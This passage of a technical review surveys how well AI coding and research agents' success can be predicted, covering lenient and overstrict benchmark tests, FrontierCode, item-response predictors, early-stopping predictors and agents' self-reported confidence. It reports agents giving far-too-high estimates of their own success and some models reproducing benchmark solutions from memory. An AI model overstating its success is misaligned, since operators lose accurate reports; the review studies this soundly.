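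Scaling every prediction by the same factor would remove most of the calibration error. Maintainers merged 325 of the 700 changes that passed, or 46%. Multiplying each prediction by that share gives 42% and 23%, and lowers the ECE to 0.032. The operator would then correctly find that no group of tasks comes near the 90% threshold.

### Why one discount is not enough

In METR's study, the right discount for test results would have depended on the project. The scaled gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A discount calculated from one project could be badly wrong for another.

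It would have depended on the model too. For each model, METR fitted two curves that predict the chance of success from a single input, how long the task would take a person. It fitted one curve to test results and the other to merge decisions. The table shows the task length at which each curve gives the model an even chance of success.

| Model | Fitted to test results | Fitted to merge decisions |
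|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second to Claude 4.5 Sonnet when judged by the tests, but level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, when judged by maintainers' decisions. This was partly because its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact minutes and the order of close results mean little. The overall drop is much more reliable. All five models are now out of date, and newer ones may have a different gap.

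### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description.

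One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the full 500, and the problems it didn't audit may include more. METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and would have accepted a rejected change on only one of 27 problems. The two findings are compatible, because code that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random either.

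Tests that are too strict make a predictor underconfident. Suppose a model correctly solves 90% of one kind of problem, but the tests reject a third of its correct solutions. A predictor fitted to those tests will predict 60%, and an operator using it would send requests the model could have solved to a person or a more expensive model. On average, these errors might cancel out the overconfidence that lenient tests cause on other tasks, but the operator would still choose the wrong requests for the model to handle.

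Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their original solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one case, it first recalled a project's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required. A predictor fitted to such results would overestimate the model's success on similar-looking tasks in private code that the model has never seen, because some of the earlier successes relied on memory.

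OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Many had tests that were too strict, but others had tests that would pass an incomplete solution. Human reviewers found tests that were too lenient in this way in 9.4% of tasks, and a review done mostly by AI agents found them in 4.1%.

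### Writing the maintainers' standard into the test

Another option is to build a benchmark around what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets.

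In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same as in the approved solution, so it would pass a behavioural test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, only the warning's first line would go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

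Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on requirements that the request leaves unstated. If a request describes a bug in one place, for example, the model may also have to fix the same bug in a similar piece of code nearby. Every model scored lower than on version 1.1, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
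|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Estimates of these models' chances based on version 1.1 would have been wrong by 9 points for one model and 26 for another, so newer systems than those METR studied also need a separate correction for each model. The stricter criteria are only part of the cause. The new tasks also come from more projects, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

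A predictor fitted to FrontierCode's results would predict maintainers' acceptance better than one fitted to ordinary tests. But it would still predict whether a change meets criteria that maintainers set in advance, some of which an LLM grades. Maintainers who judge each change as it arrives, as METR's did, are less consistent than fixed criteria.

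## Predicting coding agents on new benchmarks and for new agents

A coding agent's success, however it is judged, is harder to predict than a correct answer to an exam question. An LLM usually answers an exam question in one go, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps, reading files, editing them, running programs and reacting to the results. Differences in accuracy that are hard to detect in a single step can have a large effect over the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67%.

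Agents often recover from mistakes or change their plan, so the first half of a run can be a poor guide to how it ends. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty signals on agents that research questions on the web, and none had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which determines what tools the model has, what it remembers and how its output becomes an action. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models rank in the same order on the same tasks when the scaffold changes. The measure is near 1 when the orders agree and near 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests scientific programming. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds (the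 95% interval for the lower one runs from almost 0 to 0.58). Still, a model's results in one scaffold can be a poor guide to its results in another.

### Ability minus difficulty

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, handle the scaffold by giving it an ability of its own. They start from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of results. The chance that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ completes task $j$ is

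$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ the scaffold's and $\beta_j$ the task's difficulty.

The researchers fitted this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. In GSO, the agent must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

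Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an ability of 3.332. A scaffold called Terminus KIRA adds 0.729 to that, while Anthropic's Claude Code subtracts 0.713. The average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.907, leaving out tasks that no agent solved. With Terminus KIRA the sum is 3.332 + 0.729 − 2.907 = 1.154, which gives a 76% chance of success. These are the chances for both scaffolds on two benchmarks:

| Claude Opus 4.6 with | Average SWE-bench Verified task (difficulty −0.867) | Average GSO task (difficulty 2.907) |
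|---|---|---|
| Terminus KIRA | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Code | 97% | 43% |

The choice of scaffold hardly affects the chance of success on the easy task but changes it by 33 percentage points on the hard one. The Claude Code figures are extrapolations because the data include that scaffold only on Terminal-Bench.

A new task has no results yet, so its difficulty has to be estimated from a description. Ge and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of every task in the training data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the task's features. These features are an embedding of the task and its reference solution, and 15 ratings by LLMs. The ratings are much like the demand ratings in ADeLe and cover such things as how much specialist knowledge a task needs and how hard it is to check the result. Claude Opus 4.6 gave most of the ratings, and GPT-5.4 gave three after exploring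 the project's files as an agent.

### New tasks and withheld benchmarks

In the easier test, the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84 when it combined the embedding and the ratings. The first row of the table is a baseline that uses each agent's average success rate but no information about the task. The second and third rows use only the ratings.

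| Predictor's information | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Problem statement and project files | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Everything, including tests and solution | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |

In the harder test, Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The baseline was the model's average success rate, ignoring the scaffold.

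| Predictor's information | SWE-bench Pro withheld | GSO withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average only | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Upper bound | 0.913 | 0.912 |

Every version beat the baseline, although the GSO result is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.17 for the ratings' advantage. Adding the embedding to the ratings made predictions worse on both withheld benchmarks, though it had helped slightly on three of the four familiar ones. In ADeLe's results, detailed inputs similarly helped on familiar questions but added little on new benchmarks.

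The upper bound is unrealistically high because Ge and colleagues fitted that version of the formula to the same results they tested it on. A fairer comparison is a test in which they hid a random fifth of the results at a time but kept most results for every task and agent. The formula then reached 0.87 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.81 on GSO. On GSO, having other agents' results on the same tasks would therefore improve predictions only moderately over the 0.74 from ratings. The improvement is much larger on SWE-bench Pro.

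All these AUROCs may also overstate how well the predictor would work for an operator with a single agent. Pooling runs by different agents inflates AUROC much as pooling datasets does, because a predictor can raise its score by assigning higher probabilities of success to stronger agents. This is why a baseline with no information about the tasks could score over 0.7. Ge and colleagues give no results for individual agents.

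### What a user's request leaves out

The best predictors in the first table use the reference solution and the tests. Ge and colleagues mainly have benchmark designers in mind, who have access to both, but a user who asks an agent to fix a bug has no reference solution.

Ratings based only on the problem statement had AUROCs of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.72 on SWE-bench Pro, 0.71 on GSO and 0.79 on Terminal-Bench. An operator whose agent can open the project could also use ratings of the project's files, which raised these AUROCs by at most 0.02. The problem statement was almost enough on Terminal-Bench, but on GSO it was no better than the baseline, perhaps because a request to speed up a function gives little idea of how complicated the faster version will be.

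The results of 0.70 and 0.74 on withheld benchmarks came from a predictor that was given each task's solution as well as its problem statement. Ge and colleagues did not repeat the test with problem statements alone. Real requests come without solutions, so success on an unfamiliar kind of request would probably be harder to predict.

### New agents made of familiar parts

The formula predicted results for new agents much better than for new benchmarks. For new agents, its AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench. Baselines that used only the share of other agents that had completed each task scored 0.85 and 0.84. However, each new agent was a new pairing of a model and a scaffold that both appeared elsewhere in the training data, and other agents had already attempted every task. The formula has no ability estimate for a newly released model or a scaffold nobody has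 tested.

A predictor with a high AUROC can still give inaccurate probabilities. For 30 new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues found that the formula's predictions of ability differed by an average of 0.79 from estimates based on the agents' full results. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, an error of that size produces a prediction of 31% or 69%. Running the agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally accurate estimate without the formula's prediction, so an operator can run a fairly small test instead of relying on the assumption about pairings.

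Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar contrast when predicting agents' total scores from a subset of tasks. When the scaffold was new, the predicted and real rankings of agents still had a rank correlation of at least 0.90. But the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when just one agent was missing from the training data. Withholding a random fifth of the agents lowered that share further, to 54%, so unfamiliar scaffolds can't be the only reason for the drop.

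The evidence that model and scaffold abilities add together is weaker than it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUROC of 0.939, but using only the larger or only the smaller of the two gave 0.937, so the test barely distinguishes between very different assumptions. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, which makes it hard to separate each one's contribution from that of the model it ran.

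Ge and colleagues also found that splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part predicted missing results almost as well as giving each agent its own ability. But both versions assume that a scaffold helps or hurts equally on every task, so comparing them can't test that assumption. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. If so, a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without increasing how many it solves, and the formula would not capture this. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two abilities may stop working as companies train more models for use in specific scaffolds.

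### Watching the first steps

A predictor can avoid some of these assumptions by waiting until the agent has started. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts the outcome of a benchmark run so that developers can stop it early and save money. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing code that was already correct.

After each step, the predictor counts events such as edits, tests, errors and repeated actions, and converts the text of the agent's actions and the computer's responses into numbers. From this information, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. If either probability reaches a threshold, the run stops and the predicted outcome is recorded. Removing the reference solution mattered much less here than in Ge and colleagues' study, lowering the accuracy of these predictions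 on SWE-bench Verified from 95.0% to 93.9%.

Shi and colleagues tested agents whose model or scaffold was absent from the training data, a case the additive formula cannot handle. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.90. Toolathlon is a set of tasks that require many software tools.

| Test | Success calls: share of runs | Success calls: correct | Failure calls: share of runs | Failure calls: correct |
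|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new model | 35.7% | 92.1% | 20.5% | 93.9% |
| Toolathlon, new model | 0% | – | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 1.6% | 82.7% | 19.3% | 89.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 2.8% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 93.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, predictions of success were correct less often for a new scaffold than for a new model. The difference was larger at a threshold of 0.85, where 69.0% were correct for a new scaffold and 81.8% for a new model. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's reliance on the rhythm of a run, such as when the agent edits and tests, which the scaffold sets. Predictions of failure remained accurate with a new scaffold, but the predictor made far fewer of them.

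The effect of the same threshold also varied widely between benchmarks. A threshold of 0.90 led to a prediction of success in more than a third of the runs on SWE-bench Verified and in none on Toolathlon.

The predictor in these tests learned from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, so it had usually seen several attempts at the task it was predicting. Shi and colleagues say the method needs such past runs and is not meant for a brand-new benchmark. A user's new request also has no past runs, which makes deployment harder than these tests in one important way.

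### Two errors that the average hides

Shi and colleagues mostly report averages over many agents. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) checked whether this kind of predictor's confidence is accurate for each new agent. The study used 4,989 runs by 10 models on SWE-bench Verified. Cao left out each model in turn, trained a predictor on the other nine without reference solutions, and stopped a run as soon as either classifier reached 0.95.

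The predictor forecast success 2,465 times with an average confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% of those forecasts were correct, a gap of 0.02 between confidence and accuracy. The gap for failure forecasts was 0.11, but this figure is misleading because every Gemini 3 Pro run is labeled a success in the data, so all 25 failure forecasts for that model count as wrong. The gap for the other 332 failure forecasts is about 0.04.

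The predictor was much less accurate than average when it predicted that GPT-5-mini would succeed. Only 78.3% of those 235 predictions were correct, although the predictor's average confidence was about 97%. GPT-5-mini accounted for a tenth of all success predictions but 51 of the 132 wrong ones.

A gap like this can occur if the new agent succeeds less often than those in the training data. Cao adjusted the probabilities using each model's actual success rate, which reduced the gap for GPT-5-mini from 0.19 to 0.14. An operator with a new agent couldn't make this adjustment in advance, because it requires knowing how often the agent succeeds.

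Cao then tested whether such errors were common. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight models and used it to score both models in the pair. The median difference between the two models' adjusted gaps was 0.018 for success calls and 0.039 for failure calls, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as a sign of broad differences between agents.

But two errors persisted whichever other model was left out of the training data. The predictor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini and by about 0.11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors also appeared in each half of the tasks when Cao split them in two. They are therefore unlikely to have come from one unlucky choice of training data or a few odd tasks. The Claude result is less certain because it rests on at most about 40 failure predictions,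 and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15.

Cao looked for the same two errors on Terminal-Bench, using 15,889 runs by 29 models in a single scaffold, but could not confirm either. The predictor made no success predictions for GPT-5-mini, so that error could not be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 45 failure predictions on 14 tasks. The gap was 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26, which is consistent with no error and with one twice as large as on SWE-bench Verified. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the errors are specific to SWE-bench Verified.

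### Reusing a threshold with a new agent

An operator who reuses a threshold of 0.95 assumes the new agent will resemble earlier ones. In Cao's data, this assumption usually held. Excluding Gemini 3 Pro, 4.1% of the success predictions across the eight models other than GPT-5-mini were wrong, close to the rate implied by the predictor's confidence. For GPT-5-mini, 21.7% were wrong. This difference was not visible in the overall average, and ten models are too few to estimate how often a new agent will be such an exception.

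A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, the adjusted gap for GPT-5-mini grew from 0.11 to 0.17, because the predictor's confidence rose but its accuracy did not improve as much.

The share of runs that a predictor stops at a given threshold also varies. At 0.95, Cao's predictor stopped 57% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on Terminal-Bench. Shi and colleagues' predictor, which has nearly the same design, stopped 35% on SWE-bench Verified at that threshold. A threshold that worked well for one fitted predictor is therefore not a safe setting for another, even on the same benchmark.

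Cao recommends checking the predictor's calibration on each new agent before letting it stop runs. To do this, an operator can let the agent finish a batch of tasks, note where the predictor would have stopped each run, and compare its confidence with the actual outcomes. Success and failure calls need separate checks, since each of the persistent errors affected only one kind. The check can take many runs if the confidence threshold is strict. At a threshold of 0.975, each of Cao's predictors made only 8 to 16 failure calls for Claude Opus 4.6 across the whole benchmark.

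### From benchmark runs to users' runs

A predictor's good result on a benchmark may not carry over to the agent's work for real users. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors that use the complete record of a run to estimate whether it succeeded. Those trained only on benchmark runs had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.48 on real users' work, which is no better than chance.

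Part of the problem is that success is hard to measure in real use. Wang and colleagues counted a run as successful if the project merged the change or if the agent's code remained in the final version. Some of these labels are wrong, because several conversations can contribute to one change and users may rewrite the code themselves. But predictors trained on real runs did better with the same kinds of labels, so wrong labels can't explain the whole failure.

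The relationship between the agent's behaviour and its success also seems to change between benchmarks and real use, which is a conditional shift. On benchmarks, runs in which the agent tested or debugged too little succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real use, the same faults had smaller and less consistent effects, perhaps because a user who notices missing tests can ask for them.

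## Confidence that agents report or reveal while working

External predictors such as Cao's learn from other agents' past runs, which an operator may not have for a new kind of task. The operator can instead ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, or infer its confidence from its output probabilities or activations. But agents' stated estimates are usually far too high, and training can improve them in ways that may not hold when the tasks change.

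### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the working agent, estimate success before, during and after 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the task, the second agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything. During the task, it read the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs.

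GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. The table shows the average estimate of success, followed by the AUROC.

| Moment | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

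The estimates made before and after the task had Brier scores from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score.

Faulty tests may account for some of the overconfidence. OpenAI considered roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken. If the agents had solved all of these correctly and the tests had failed every one, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average estimates made after the task. In this extreme case, the gap would be small for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, so its real size is uncertain for those two models.

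For all three models, estimates made before the task were slightly better at ranking successes above failures than ordinary reviews made afterwards, but with 100 tasks the differences are well within the margin of error. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer too trusting. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance before the task because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

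Estimates usually fell during a run, but this was little help in spotting failures. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Its calibration error of about 0.2 at the second and third checks looked fairly good, mainly because the average estimate was falling past the true success rate of 27%.

Instructions to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell equally on successes and failures, which improved calibration but did not help distinguish them. Rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews to fit the observed outcomes improved calibration much more, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates must be close to the average success rate and would rarely help an operator decide which changes to accept.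 Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes when they were told to look for bugs, although these differences could be due to chance.

### Confidence at the end of a run

Agents can sometimes judge a finished run well. In the study by Li and colleagues, signals were weak at the halfway point, but the confidence that research agents stated at the end had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across five models and three benchmarks.

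They attribute the late improvement to changes of approach. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, 87% of runs changed approach at least once, and the average run had 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence in the middle of a run may therefore refer to an approach it is about to abandon.

Agents on Terminal-Bench changed direction much less often, perhaps because their commands alter files and so limit what they can do next. Their confidence was also more informative at the halfway point, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, rising to between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. So the use of coding tasks can't by itself explain the weak results in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that their reviewer saw only the finished change, while Li and colleagues' agents had the history of their own run. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the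 two studies can't show whether this is the reason.

Even when confidence ranked the runs well, it was too high. Halfway through the research runs, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. At the end, average confidence was still 65%, with an expected calibration error of 0.34. An operator could use the final confidence to choose which runs to repeat, but not as a probability of success. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps.

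### Have newer models improved?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, while τ-bench simulates customer service. After each task, the agent rated its confidence with the full history of the run available.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Both measures were modestly worse on GAIA's harder questions, though this varied by model.

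Calibration can improve just because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.40 if it succeeds half the time and 0.05 if it succeeds 85% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from greater ability rather than better self-assessment, and could disappear on harder tasks.

Marking errors also affect measured calibration. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration for most agents, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The smaller set makes comparisons between models less precise, and the researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark.

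### Signs of confidence in the run

An agent's output probabilities provide another measure of confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarised these probabilities in 48 numbers that described, for example, how much the probabilities varied within a step, how they changed between steps, and how they looked at the start and end. A logistic regression then estimated the chance of success from these numbers.

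The researchers fitted this predictor to one benchmark and used it on others without refitting. Bracketed figures in the table are for a predictor fitted to the test benchmark itself. SimpleQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Fitted to | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
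| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
| Seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

Moving the predictor from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam left its ranking unchanged but put its probabilities off by about 50 percentage points on average, probably because agents succeed far less often on that exam. An operator who kept the old acceptance threshold could accept many failures. Fitting the predictor to seven varied benchmarks improved its calibration on GAIA, but its ranking was still weak.

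Activations contain more information about an agent's success than output probabilities do, at least on familiar tasks. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. For all nine combinations of model and task type, the better of their two activation-based methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' method. They fitted and tested each predictor on a single type of task, so these results don't show whether it would work on another.

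### Training an agent on final outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to give better estimates. At each step, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B writes its next action and a confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the outcome $Y$ is known (1 for success, 0 for failure), every step in the attempt earns a reward for its confidence. In the basic version this is

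$$r=1-(c-Y)^2.$$

If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb E[r]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=p$. For an attempt with a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43.

Hathidara first trained and tested the model on recorded runs in three text-based environments. The AUROCs below compare individual steps, and a step counts as a success if the attempt it belongs to eventually succeeded.

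| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

A simple rule that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained confidence still predicted success better than chance after adjustment for both, so training had added some information beyond these two measures. The WebShop result is imprecise because there were at most 23 successes.

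### Why a step counter can look like foresight

Step number predicts success when failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Suppose every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failed attempt runs to the 30-step limit. A rule that lowers confidence with each step has an AUROC of 0.83 over all steps, because only failed attempts reach steps 11 to 30. At the first step, when an operator could save the most by stopping a failing attempt, the rule gives every attempt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

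The rule stops working if the lengths of attempts change. If the new tasks take 25 steps to complete and the limit stays at 30, the rule's AUROC falls to 0.58. If successful attempts take 10 steps but failing agents give up after 5, it falls to 0.25, far worse than chance.

Differences in task difficulty inflate the AUROC much as pooling easy and hard datasets does. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of two tasks, succeeding five times at the easy one and once at the hard one. If it reports 80% confidence on every easy attempt and 20% on every hard one, the AUROC over all the attempts is 0.83, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. On tasks of similar difficulty, its AUROC drops to 0.5.

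To separate these effects, Hathidara trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld, six per task, and tested it on 128 new tasks. The pooled AUROC compares steps from any successful attempt with steps from any failed one. The between-task AUROC replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task, so only differences in task difficulty remain. The within-task AUROC compares steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task. A stricter version compares only steps with the same step number, which removes the effects of both difficulty and progress and leaves only the agent's ability to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

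| Comparison | Steps | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task, same step number | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Step number alone is no better than chance over the first three steps, so it can't explain the pooled gain there. The gain seems to come from recognising sooner which tasks are hard for the agent. The within-task results did not clearly improve, and none of the versions met the criterion for success Hathidara had set in advance. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

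Recognising hard tasks early can still be useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But in the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence, success rates were 35–36%, no better than before training. And if an agent can only recognise hard tasks, its confidence gives an operator no reason to abandon one attempt at a task and start another.

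Training reduced the expected calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly by lowering the agent's confidence. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that learned such low estimates could be badly underconfident on easier tasks.

### Little evidence from other environments

Hathidara describes a live experiment in TextWorld as transfer to a second environment, but the agent was trained again there. The experiment tests whether the training method works in another environment, not whether confidence learned in one stays accurate in another. No reported experiment tested a trained agent in a new environment without retraining it.

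In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. Its overall value after training was only 0.51, and a control agent that Hathidara rewarded for the correct answer format but not for accurate confidence scored 0.52. The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed a small pooled gain on ALFWorld, from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance.

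### Failure alarms for robots

A robot's failure can injure someone or break equipment, so a useful alarm has to come before the mistake. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an alarm for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A probe uses the model's activations to update a failure score during the task. The researchers trained the probe on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn warning signs rather than the aftermath of a failure.

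The probe lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues scored it by the percentage of failures it detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm equally likely to go off in failed and successful runs would score at most 20.

| Tasks withheld from training | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual simulated tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 |
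| A whole skill, such as stacking | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| One real-robot task | 47.6 | 25.8 |

The study used a method called Learn then Test to set the alarm threshold. The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect in time. The method then tests possible thresholds on a separate set of runs and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none qualifies, the method certifies no threshold.

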